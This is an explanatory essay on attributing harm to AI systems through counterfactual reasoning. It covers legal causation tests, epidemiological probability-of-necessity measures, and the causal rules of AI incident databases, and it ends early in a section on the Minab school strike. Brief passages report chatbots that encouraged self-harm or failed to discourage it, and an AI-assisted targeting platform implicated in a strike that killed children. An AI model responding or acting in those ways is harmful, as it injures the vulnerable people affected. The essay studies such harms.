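# Counterfactual attribution of harm when AI is one link in a longer chain

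## The tests for whether AI caused a harm

Counterfactual attribution of harm means deciding whether something caused a harm, and how much of it, by working out what would have happened without that thing. Lawyers do this in cases against drivers and drug companies, and epidemiologists do it when they study cigarettes. For artificial intelligence, the work has fallen to judges, legislators, the people who keep databases of AI incidents, and the evaluators who test AI systems for dangerous abilities. It is difficult for all of them because an AI system seldom harms anyone on its own. Somebody also supplied its data and somebody acted on its output, and some institution should have checked both.

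In a hypothetical case, a patient's kidneys have begun to fail, but the hospital record still shows last year's healthy test results. An AI prescribing tool uses the record and recommends a full dose of a drug that the kidneys have to clear. A doctor with eleven people waiting approves the recommendation in four seconds. The drug builds up and injures the patient. Did the outdated record, the AI tool or the doctor cause the injury, or did more than one of them?

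### The but-for test

Courts in the English-speaking world usually start from the but-for test, under which a factor caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, uses this test in its Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of US tort law. Under Section 26, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Causation in Fact*, conduct is a factual cause "when the harm would not have occurred absent the conduct".

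Under the but-for test, the harm in the hospital case had at least two causes. If the record had been current, the tool would have recommended a smaller dose, so the stale record was a cause. If the doctor had taken another minute, they would have noticed the patient's swollen ankles and ordered a new blood test, so the hurried approval was also a cause. A harm can have any number of but-for causes, and courts commonly hold several people liable for one injury.

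The test is harder to apply to the tool, because removing it leaves open how the doctor would have chosen the dose. The tool made no difference if the doctor would have prescribed the full dose from the same outdated record, but it did if the doctor would have calculated the dose by hand and questioned the patient while doing so. The answer depends on the baseline, meaning the situation without the AI system that one compares with the actual outcome, and nothing about the injury itself determines what the baseline should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* treats this as a vagueness in the meaning of the test, separate from any shortage of evidence.

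Lawyers sometimes narrow the question by removing only the wrongful aspect of what someone did. In one old railway case, a speeding train reached a spot just as a tree was falling there. Without the journey there would have been no collision, but speeding as such was not necessary for it, since the train would also have missed the tree at any other speed, higher or lower. In the hospital example, this test would keep the tool and remove only its flaw, such as its failure to flag year-old results. That can give a different answer from imagining the hospital with no tool at all.

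The evidence needed to apply the tests can also be missing. In the encyclopedia's example, someone has culpably destroyed the life preserver on a seagoing tug, and a crewman falls overboard and drowns. It may be hard to know whether anyone would have thought to throw the life preserver, in time and far enough. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) points to further difficulties with AI, whose supply chains involve many actors and whose systems are technically intricate. Investigators examined in detail the 2018 crash in which an Uber test vehicle killed someone in Arizona. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), even that may not be enough to separate failures of human oversight from bad sensor programming or flaws in the AI system.

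### Where the test breaks down

The but-for test can fail even with perfect evidence. Suppose the doctor received the tool's recommendation together with a note from a senior colleague advising the same full dose, and either alone would have led to the harm. Removing just one of them would not have prevented it, so under the but-for test, neither caused it. This is called overdetermination, where two or more causes are each enough to produce the harm. In the textbook example, two fires, each big enough to burn down a house, merge before they reach it. Courts reject the conclusion that neither fire burned the house, and they hold the culpable fire-starter liable.

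Pre-emption raises the same problem, except that one cause takes effect before the other can. For example, the tool's order reaches the pharmacy at noon, and the drug injures the patient. If the order hadn't arrived, a second doctor using the same record would have ordered the same dose at one o'clock. The patient would have been injured either way, yet few people would hesitate to say that the noon order caused the injury.

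The but-for test counts too many omissions as causes. A patient might have escaped injury if the pharmacist had queried the dose, if the laboratory had telephoned, or if the patient's cousin, a kidney specialist, had visited that day. If any one of these would have prevented the injury, the test counts its absence as a cause. Courts generally ignore an omission unless the person had a duty to act, for instance because they had a special relationship with the patient, had undertaken to help, or had created the danger.

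Sometimes two checks are missing and fixing either one alone would not have prevented the harm, as when the vendor shipped no warning and the doctor would have clicked past any warning. Courts usually find no liability for such overdetermined omissions, although they do find it in the case of the two fires. Complaints about AI are often about a missing safeguard, so this difference could decide real cases.

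Describing the harm more exactly can identify causes that would otherwise be missed, but it can also make trivial events count as causes. Under the commentary to the Model Penal Code, a template for US criminal statutes, the question is whether this very harm would otherwise have occurred where, when and how it did. Each of the merged fires then counts as a cause, because one fire alone would have burned the house a little differently. But there is no obvious place to stop adding detail, and with enough of it almost any earlier event becomes a cause. If the patient's injury is described down to the second and the exact level of drug in the blood, the porter who held the lift for the nurse becomes one of its causes.

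### Three repairs

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a better-known repair, the NESS test, in 1985. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* recounts that he built on work by H.L.A. Hart, Tony Honoré and J.L. Mackie. NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough for the harm and would not have been enough without it, even if other sets were also enough.

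In the overdetermined hospital case, the tool's recommendation, the doctor's willingness to follow it and the failing kidneys form a sufficient set. Without the recommendation, that set is no longer sufficient, so the recommendation is a cause. The colleague's note is a cause for the same reason, as a necessary part of another sufficient set. The one o'clock order in the pre-emption case is not a cause, because nobody placed it. Similarly, a fire that arrives after the house is gone is not a cause, because its set would need a house that is still standing.

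Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, called Wright's work the most successful and influential in its area and thought no critic had undermined its central idea. Epidemiologists use much the same model. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, describe a disease as the product of several possible mechanisms, each requiring all of its component causes. In AI auditing, *AUDITA* (2026) uses the NESS test to trace bad outcomes in systems of several AI agents, and ties omissions to duties so that not every failure to act counts as a cause.

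The weak point of the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test is that an investigator must state which conditions were sufficient for the harm. Physics determines what is enough to burn a house, but it is much harder to state what is enough to make a tired doctor approve a recommendation, and an investigator who cannot state this cannot really apply the test. Section 27 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts has a narrower rule, under which each of several acts that occurred counts as a factual cause if it would have been a but-for cause in the absence of the others.

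Earlier Restatements used the looser substantial-factor test, under which a court considers whether the conduct contributed more than trivially to the harm. This test can handle the two fires, but mainly because it is so vague. Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, quotes the torts scholar Dobbs's remark that it is "not so much a test as an incantation", and warns that it lets courts find causation where the conduct was neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm. The Restatement (Third) dropped it. The top court of Massachusetts found the reasons persuasive and, as Garmisa (2021) reports, went back to but-for in most cases, including those with several alleged causes. Courts elsewhere still use the substantial-factor test, notably in California, whose Supreme Court adopted it for negligence in a 1991 case that Ayanian cites in *AI Companies Could Be Liable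 for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*.

The most exact repair comes from computer science, where Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a formal account of actual causation, meaning the causation of a particular event rather than a general tendency. An investigator first lists the relevant variables (did the noon order go in, did the one o'clock order go in, did the patient get the drug) and writes equations for how each depends on the others. Under the definition in Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), the investigator then changes the candidate cause while holding any chosen set of the other facts at their actual values. The candidate is a cause if the harm disappears for at least one such set, provided the candidate contains no superfluous parts. Holding no facts fixed gives the ordinary but-for test, so every but-for cause still counts.

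In Halpern's running example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so Suzy's throw is a cause. No choice of facts to hold fixed makes Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock shatters the bottle whether or not he throws. By the same test, the noon order is a cause in the hospital's pre-emption case, because the patient is fine if we hold fixed that no order went in at one o'clock and remove the noon order.

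If lightning and an arsonist's match are each enough to burn a forest, removing only one would not prevent the fire. Under the 2015 definition, the two together are the cause, and each is only part of it. Under Halpern and Pearl's two earlier definitions, each is a cause by itself. Another of Halpern's examples is closer to AI misuse. One person loads a gun that a second person never fires, and a third kills the prisoner with a different gun. Loading the unused gun was not a cause of the death. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that gives an attacker instructions is not a cause of the harm if the attacker uses other instructions.

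What counts as a cause can depend on which variables the model includes. If the forest fire model also records whether the fire started by match alone, by lightning alone or by both, the match and the lightning each become full causes. Halpern considers this a feature, because a model with those variables is meant for people who care how the fire started. But it also means that two investigators can agree on every fact and still disagree about the cause. The field hasn't settled on one definition, either. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls the Halpern–Pearl definitions by far the most influential, counts dozens of papers trying to improve on Pearl's account, and compares twelve formal definitions of its own before recommending one. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one.

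### From factual cause to legal responsibility

The discussion so far has covered factual cause, but a harm has far too many factual causes to hold everyone behind them responsible. Open Casebook's *Proximate Cause (Scope of Responsibility)* describes a driver who carelessly backs into a Porsche. Its owner, a leading trauma surgeon, has to wait for a taxi, and a patient dies in the care of a less experienced intern. The driver may well be a but-for cause of the death, but whether the driver should be liable for it is a separate question.

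Proximate cause is the legal limit on which factual causes count for liability, and courts usually set it by foreseeability and closeness to the harm. The name is misleading because the issue is responsibility, and the responsible party is often not the one nearest the harm. The Restatement (Third) instead uses the term "scope of liability", and limits it to "harms that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". For example, dropping a can of nitroglycerin is careless because it might explode. If the can instead cuts a bystander's toe and the bystander bleeds to death, the death is outside that risk. In the hospital example, an overdose is the risk that makes it careless to sell a prescribing tool that ignores the age of test results. If the patient had instead stormed out over the tool's recommendation, slipped on the ice and broken a wrist, the tool would still be a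 factual cause of the injury, but a court would be unlikely to hold the vendor liable for it.

A superseding cause is a later event, such as a freak flood, or a later act that breaks the legal link between earlier conduct and the harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a person's act qualifies only if it comes after the defendant's and is voluntary, done by a responsible agent free of coercion. The act must be highly culpable, which usually means intentional and sometimes reckless, but never merely negligent. The person's motive must also not come from the defendant.

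The doctor who approved the dose in four seconds was negligent at worst, so by these conditions the approval does not relieve the vendor of responsibility. If a nurse had noticed the overdose and maliciously doubled it, that probably would. The condition about motive is difficult for chatbot makers because a plaintiff can argue that the conversation created the motive.

*Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation* (Abrams, 2023) argues that courts should trace causes back from the injury and can stop once the nearer ones are enough to absorb the responsibility. On this view, a later wrongdoer relieves an earlier one for that reason, not because the earlier one is more distant from the injury. The number of steps between the vendor and the patient therefore matters less than whether the doctor and the hospital together account for what went wrong.

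Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, want lawyers to use causal words only for factual cause and to argue about responsibility openly. Courts sometimes relieve defendants of liability for an injury they caused because it would almost certainly have happened anyway through something for which nobody was responsible. Wright and Puppe call this the "no worse off" limitation and complain that people often confuse it with the but-for test. For example, if the kidney disease alone would have done the same damage by evening, the tool's noon order still caused the injury, but the vendor might owe nothing.

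### Measuring causation in a population

All these tests require someone to reconstruct the individual case. Often nobody can, and the evidence consists of rates of harm in groups. Lawyers in toxic-substance cases therefore distinguish general causation (whether this kind of thing can cause this kind of harm) from specific causation (whether it caused this person's harm). The measures below come mostly from epidemiology and apply to AI with little change.

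Suppose that, in the long run, a harm follows in 6% of cases with an AI system (p₁ = 0.06) and in 4% of cases without it (p₀ = 0.04). The example uses long-run rates because, with only 100 cases in each group, a difference of two cases could easily be luck.

| Measure | Formula | 6 versus 4 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift | p₁ − p₀ | 2 percentage points |
| Relative risk (RR) | p₁ / p₀ | 1.5 |
| Attributable fraction among cases with AI | (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = 1 − 1/RR | one third |
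| Probability of necessity, comparable groups | from max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ to min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁ | between one third and 1 |
| Probability of necessity, if AI also never prevents the harm | 1 − 1/RR | one third |

Safety evaluators mostly use "uplift" for a person's chance of completing some task, such as a laboratory procedure, with the AI system minus their chance without it. When the baseline is a person with existing tools and information, the difference measures marginal risk, the risk that the system adds beyond those resources. The attributable fraction, the share of harms in excess of the baseline, shrinks if the total includes harms to people who never used the system. For example, if 100 users suffer 6 harms, 2 of them in excess of the baseline, the fraction is a third. Including 100 non-users who suffer 4 harms lowers it to a fifth.

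The probability of necessity is the one that matters to an injured person. It is the probability that a harm which followed an exposure would not have happened without it:

PN = P(no harm if the AI had been absent, given that the AI was present and the harm happened)

This is the but-for test expressed as a probability. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, proved that rates alone cannot determine this probability, because nobody observes the same case both with and without the exposure. The rates do set bounds on it. The single figure of one third requires assuming that the groups with and without AI are comparable and that the AI never prevents the harm. Under those assumptions, four of the six harms would have happened anyway, and the other two, one third of the total, would not.

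Civil courts generally require claimants to show that AI more likely than not caused their harm. If 6 in 100 users are harmed, and 4 would have been harmed without AI, each of the six can show a probability of only one third, so all of them lose. Among a million users, nobody could recover damages using the rates alone for the 20,000 harms that would not have happened without AI. The standard can also compensate too many people. This happens when the relative risk (RR) exceeds 2, a threshold courts have often used, because the probability that AI caused a given harm, 1 − 1/RR, is then more than one half. If 9 in 100 users are harmed rather than 6, all nine could win, including the four who would have been injured anyway.

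The assumption that AI never prevents the harm is doubtful for any tool that people adopt because it helps. A prescribing tool that misses some overdoses presumably catches others. Suppose it prevents all four injuries that doctors working alone would have caused, and injures six patients who would have been safe. The totals are still six injuries with the tool and four without it. However, the tool is now a but-for cause of all six, so the probability of necessity is 1. If it prevents only two of the four, the probability is two thirds, which is enough to win in court. So a relative risk of 1.5 does not show that AI probably did not cause a given injury. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking, explains that relative risk gives a lower bound on the probability of causation, and that a relative risk below 2 leaves open whether causation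 is more likely than not.

Comparability can fail just as badly. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 of 1,000 people given the drug die, against 14 of 1,000 without it, which suggests a probability of necessity of only 12.5%. Outside the trial, where people choose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users die and 28 of 1,000 non-users. That looks like a splendid drug. But put the two sets of figures together. The trial implies that if none of these 2,000 people had taken the drug, 28 would have died, and 28 non-users did die. They already account for every death to be expected without the drug, so the two users who died must be extra. As a formula:

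PN ≥ [P(harm) − P(harm if nobody were exposed)] / P(exposed and harmed) = (0.015 − 0.014) / 0.001 = 1

Sampling error aside, the drug certainly killed both of them. Tian and Pearl contrived the numbers, but the same lesson applies to AI systems that people choose to use. A trial or usage statistics alone can be very misleading, but the two together can sometimes settle whether the system caused the harm. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how partial knowledge of the causal structure can further tighten the bounds on the probability of causation.

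Counting excess cases can miss harms that an exposure only hastened. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, imagine soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Within 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, when 18 would have done so without the exposure. The radiation may have caused six of the cases and had no effect on the other 18. Or it may have brought every case forward by five years, in which case it contributed to all 24, six of which would otherwise have fallen outside the 20-year window. The excess is 6 of 24 either way. According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts count an exposure as a cause if without it the harm would have happened later or not at all, so in the second scenario radiation would be a cause of every case. The third of harms in the 6-versus-4 example likewise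 leaves out any that the AI hastened but that would still have happened within the period of study.

Evidence about the individual can also change the figure. For this reason, the American Law Institute considers a fixed requirement of doubled risk usually inappropriate, in a comment reproduced in Open Casebook's *Restatement (Third) of Torts on General v. Specific Causation*. A plaintiff may have had a heavier exposure than the people in the study, or may be able to rule out other causes. Suppose that three of the four background harms per hundred come from a cause that one patient can rule out, and that the causes act independently. For that patient, the comparison changes from 6 against 4 to 3 against 1. The relative risk is then 3, and the probability that the injury would not have happened without the AI is two thirds.

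## How incident databases decide that AI was involved

The people who run incident databases make a causal judgement about every report they receive, usually from news stories, with no witnesses to question and no comparison group. The best-documented case is the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive maintained by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. It grew out of a 2018 spreadsheet, launched in November 2020, and took aviation as one of its models. According to the AIID's *Defining an "AI Incident"*, commercial aviation owes much of its safety to a shared archive of past accidents and close calls, and deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970.

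### The AI Incident Database's rule

Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide whether it describes an incident. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, set out the rules for editors, which reached their second version on 1 October 2026. An incident is an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is "implicated". The word "alleged" matters, because editors record what sources claim and do not rule on whether the claims are true. They apply five questions:

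1. Is there a specific event, as opposed to a general risk or trend?
2. Does a source establish that some AI system was involved, even if nobody knows which one?
3. Did the AI help to produce the harm?
4. Was there a harm, or a credible near harm, that goes beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

A legal citation invented by AI counts as an incident once a lawyer files it in court, but usually not if someone catches it in a private draft. Thousands of complaints about a chatbot outage do not count unless the outage had serious consequences, such as interrupting emergency care.

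Editors use a qualified but-for test to decide whether AI helped to produce the harm. They consider whether the specific harm would probably have occurred "in substantially the same way" without the AI. If so, the AI was not implicated. An implicated AI does not have to be the sole or dominant cause, and implication does not mean that the developer broke the law or that the system was defective.

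Atherton and McGregor word the counterfactual in more than one way. In their summary of the method, the editor imagines the event without the AI system. In the detailed rules, the editor removes the system's "action, output, omission, or delegated authority". The two wordings can give different answers. In the hospital case, the doctor might have prescribed the same overdose without the tool, but not with a tool that flagged year-old test results. The tool would then be implicated only under the second wording, which covers omissions.

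Near harms require a second counterfactual, about what would have happened if nobody had intervened. An event counts as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that is a near harm, but if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, it usually is not. A voice-cloning scam also qualifies if a bank employee stops the transfer at the last moment and a source documents the sequence of events.

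### Describing the event more or less finely

The result of the test can depend heavily on how the harm is described, as the guide's own examples show. Editors include scams that use a deepfake, a synthetic imitation of a real person, even when the tool that made it worked exactly as its developer intended. But fraudsters impersonated people long before AI. Suppose a fraudster clones a finance director's voice and persuades an employee to transfer money. The AI could fail the test if the harm is that the company lost money to an impostor, because a forged email might have done the same. It easily passes if the harm is that an employee sent money after hearing the director's voice.

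The words "in substantially the same way" favour the more detailed description of the harm, since a forged email is a rather different way to lose the money. This approach resembles the Model Penal Code's solution for merged fires and has the same weakness. Once the description of the harm includes the AI's part in it, the AI will almost always count as a cause. Only the word "substantially" limits this, and editors must judge case by case how much difference it allows.

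The guide's example of a data leak raises the opposite problem. A company's AI programme exposes employee data because conventional access controls fail. If the company had never started the programme, it might never have gathered the data, and there would have been no leak. On that baseline, the programme is a but-for cause. If the editor instead removes only the AI model and leaves the data in place, the leak still happens.

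Atherton and McGregor put the leak outside the database's scope because AI was the purpose of the programme, not the mechanism of the harm. Editors likewise exclude stories in which AI is only incidentally connected, for instance because an AI company employs someone involved. Excluding the leak is sensible, but it goes beyond a but-for test. It is closer to the limit courts place on scope of liability, because the leak did not come from anything AI does.

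*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a harder case from the database's early years, when editors had at least nine reports about facial recognition that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. The system was not known to have misidentified any Palestinian. Editors could have treated its existence as a harm to privacy and equal treatment. But McGregor and his co-authors point out that Palestinians might argue the checkpoints' human operators would impose those harms even without the cameras. In that case the AI fails the test, whereas a documented misidentification would have passed it. To avoid discarding such reports, they proposed a separate category of "issues" for harms that have yet to occur or be detected.

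How editors divide events into incidents affects the count as much as the causal test does. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal harmed thousands of families, but the database records it as one incident. An influence campaign, by contrast, can have its own record alongside separate records for individual deepfakes within it. A category of "variants" was also proposed for repeated events with the same system, similar causes and similar harms, because editors could not write a new record for every misidentification.

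### Three other rules

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, defines incidents more broadly. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The same phrase appears in the EU's definition of a serious incident. The harms include injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. If harm is plausible but has not happened, the event is a "hazard".

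This definition contains no explicit counterfactual, and "indirectly" has no clear limit. The definition also covers the development of a system as well as its behaviour. The leak from the AI programme would probably qualify, because a company that gathers data to build an AI system and then exposes that data has arguably violated its employees' rights during development.

Language models apply the OECD's definition. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. About 1,000 events a day concern AI. A small model, GPT-4o mini, discards the ones that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards, and a larger one, GPT-4o, classifies the rest. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event takes the majority label. For example, if the models first label an event an incident but then label two of its three articles hazards,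 the event becomes a hazard. So whether an event is recorded as an incident or a hazard can depend on which newspapers covered it.

The OECD gives two figures for the number of incidents and hazards its monitor identifies each day, about 10 and an average of 30. The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and after that it is likely to treat new articles about the event as a separate one by mistake. It could therefore count a lawsuit filed months after an injury as a new incident, whereas AIID editors would add the lawsuit to the original record.

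The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, has a narrower rule. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) requires a "direct link" between the harm and the behaviour of an AI system. The AI need not be the only cause, but being part of a larger system that caused harm is not enough.

In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had not applied its brakes after a maintenance check. Hoffmann and Frase do not count this as AI harm, since nothing the AI did led to the crash. They do count the 2018 Uber crash in Arizona, because the vehicle's model had trouble classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognised the victim too late. The direct-link rule therefore does not require separating the model's contribution from that of the human safety driver, which investigators may never be able to do.

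Whether the automation counts as a cause in the Delhi case also depends on the baseline. A human driver in the cab might have noticed the train rolling and stopped it. The automation could therefore be a but-for cause when compared with having no automation, but not when compared with the same system behaving differently. Hoffmann and Frase allow both comparisons in their longer explanation, which requires only that the harm depended on either the system's involvement or its behaviour. But their verdict on Delhi follows only from the comparison of behaviour.

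The rule became looser in practice. Under the instructions on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, annotators answer "yes" if they can directly link the technology's behaviour to an outcome that "may not have occurred" had the technology behaved differently. This is a much weaker test than "would not have occurred". The doctor in the hospital case may well have prescribed a smaller dose if the tool had recommended one, so an annotator could answer "yes" without deciding what the doctor would probably have done.

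CSET's full definition of AI harm excludes many incidents. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* compare all the incidents that CSET annotated with those that met the definition. Of the 268 sector labels in the full set, 174, or about 65%, remain among the incidents that met it. An incident can have several labels, so this is not quite the share of incidents that qualified. Education falls from 15 labels to 6, but law enforcement falls only from 16 to 14. The definition requires an AI system, a harmed entity, a harm or risk of harm, and a direct link between the AI and the harm, so the direct-link requirement cannot account for the whole reduction.

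The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label incidents that editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) have already accepted. One label, "Entity", records what the source presents as the main cause of the risk. In the version of these labels on the AIID, that cause is AI for 699 incidents, humans for 281 and something else for 8.

The label allows only one main cause, even for events with several but-for causes, so the 71% figure can't be read as AI's share of the harm in these incidents. None of the causal tests so far can identify a "main" cause. In the hospital case, the outdated record, the tool and the doctor might all be necessary for the overdose, yet the model has to label the main cause as either AI or human. The AI category also covers more than machines acting on their own. In the same set of labels, 416 incidents are intentional. Even if all 281 incidents with a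 human main cause are intentional, at least 127 of the 416 are labelled with AI as the main cause, and someone presumably intended many of those harms.

| Rule | Causal requirement | Who applies it | The leak from an AI programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Without the AI, the harm would probably have been absent or substantially different | Human editors | Excluded |
| OECD | Developing, using or malfunctioning AI directly or indirectly leads to harm | Language models | Probably included |
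| CSET | A direct link between the AI's behaviour and the harm | Two annotators per incident | Excluded, since no AI behaviour caused it |
| MIT tracker | The entity that the source presents as the main cause | A language model | Never considered, since AIID editors exclude it |

The totals differ widely. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* lists 1,600 AIID incidents in its tracker. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined the AIID, the OECD monitor and another collection, AIAAIC. They screened the OECD's records for actual harm and a contribution from AI, merged duplicates, and arrived at 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Of these, 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC together and 6,129 from the OECD monitor.

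The OECD's looser definition cannot explain all of that difference, because its monitor searches world news automatically, while the AIID depends on submissions and a small group of editors. To isolate the effect of the causal rule, someone would have to apply all the rules to the same reports. CSET's before-and-after comparison comes closest to that here.

### How far annotators agree

Paeth and colleagues accept that the but-for question may be unanswerable. Reporters seldom know how a system was configured, customers may have modified it, and its logs may be incomplete or gone. Even developers may not know enough to say what would have happened otherwise. Paeth and colleagues argue that incidents should still be collected, since aviation investigators also work with uncertainty, and they recommend recording which facts are known and which are only likely.

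Annotators also disagree about whether there was any harm. Hoffmann and Frase found more disagreement over intangible harms than over injuries or deaths. In one case, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and missed much of the match. Some people would call that a disappointment for the fans, while others would say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress. CSET repeatedly refined its definitions, but Paeth and colleagues report that this reduced the variation between annotators without removing it.

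The published figures on agreement are few and come from small samples. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently classified 10 incidents. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was only 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU's AI Act. The experts then discussed their differences and agreed on consensus labels, and the researchers compared eight language models against those labels.

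On the causal labels, all eight models agreed with the consensus more often than the two experts agreed with each other. This is limited evidence of the models' accuracy. When two people disagree and then compromise, the consensus often matches one of them, so each expert would probably also agree with the consensus more often than with the other expert. Also, one of the three causal labels is whether the risk arose before or after deployment. The AIID's published label is "after" for 958 of 988 incidents, so a model could get nearly all of these right by always answering "after".

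Allmendinger and colleagues report higher agreement. Their main coder, the language model Claude Opus 5.5, reached a kappa of 0.92 against a human on 100 incidents. Agreement between Opus and a smaller Claude model was 0.88 to 0.90 on the type of risk but 0.66 to 0.84 on which organisation had deployed the system. The comparison with a human is more informative, because two models from one company may make the same mistakes. Neither group measured agreement on the but-for question. A database's editors could label the kind of harm very consistently and still disagree about whether AI had made any difference.

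### Why a rising count is not a rising rate

Nearly all of this evidence comes from journalists. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of them. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, warns that press coverage overrepresents events that attract attention or fit current debates. In March 2023, more than 99% of the AIID's reports were in English. Harms that build up gradually, such as the effects of relying on AI at school, may never produce an event to report.

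Press coverage probably affects the causal judgement too. A reporter who writes about an accident because AI was involved will naturally describe it in terms of the AI, and an editor who starts from that description is likely to conclude that the harm would not have happened in the same way without it. If the reporter had written about understaffing at the hospital, the same overdose might never have reached the database. Sometimes a story does not identify the AI. Of the 3,828 malicious-use incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, 1,706 had no named provider or deployer. In those cases, an editor might be able to imagine whether the scam would have happened without AI in general, but not whether it would have happened without a particular company's product.

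The number of incidents has certainly risen. The AIID had just over 300 in late 2022, more than 750 in 2024 and more than 1,200 by October 2025, before reaching the 1,600 now in the MIT tracker. But a count combines several things, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain:

recorded incidents = exposure × harms per exposure × share of harms that get recorded

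Exposure means the number of opportunities for harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. If people use AI three times as much and nothing else changes, the incident count triples even though each use is as dangerous as before. The count also rises if journalists become more interested. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) applies methods from disease surveillance to the AIID, including corrections for reporting delays, but still treats the results as patterns of reporting, not true incident rates. Where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when the harm began and the date in the database, the database date was typically 117 days later, and for a quarter of incidents it was at least 485 days later.

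In an example about chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues estimate in how many conversations US users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching records in the AIID | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Matching records in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | nearly 10 times |
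| Conversations seeking support (estimate) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations with a harmful response (estimate) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harmful responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | down by nearly half |

On these estimates, a given chatbot conversation became safer, although the total number of harmful responses still grew. Anyone who looked only at the databases would think that chatbots had become far more dangerous. Much of the rise in the OECD's records came from duplicates and from stories that combined many cases. After removing these, Mengesha and colleagues found one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025.

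These rough estimates apply OpenAI's ChatGPT figures to every chatbot, although some of the best-known cases involve teenagers and companion apps, where the rates could be quite different. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for uncertainty, they put the probability that exposure had risen while harm per conversation had fallen at only 58.6%. Cars are easier to assess because miles driven are a natural measure of exposure. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at a US standards agency, McGregor (2026) used autonomous cars as an example of a technology that is spreading while becoming safer per mile.

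A falling rate of bad responses also does not mean that the rate of harm caused by AI is falling. Some people who received a bad response would have hurt themselves without it, some would not have, and others may have come to no harm. Mengesha and colleagues add that a full analysis would subtract the harm AI prevents by displacing other causes, which incident databases do not record.

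## The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to the United States, counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime. Egypt Independent cites Iranian state media's toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

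US forces had planned the campaign with Maven, an AI targeting platform made by the data company Palantir. Maven included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Within a week, some in the press were blaming AI for the strike. Incident databases then recorded it, but their records differ on what the AI did.

The Pentagon's investigation might settle much of this. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the region, received the findings in April, but the Pentagon had not published them as of 23 October. Senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). Most of what the public knows about the decisions behind the strike therefore comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

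### From an old record to a strike

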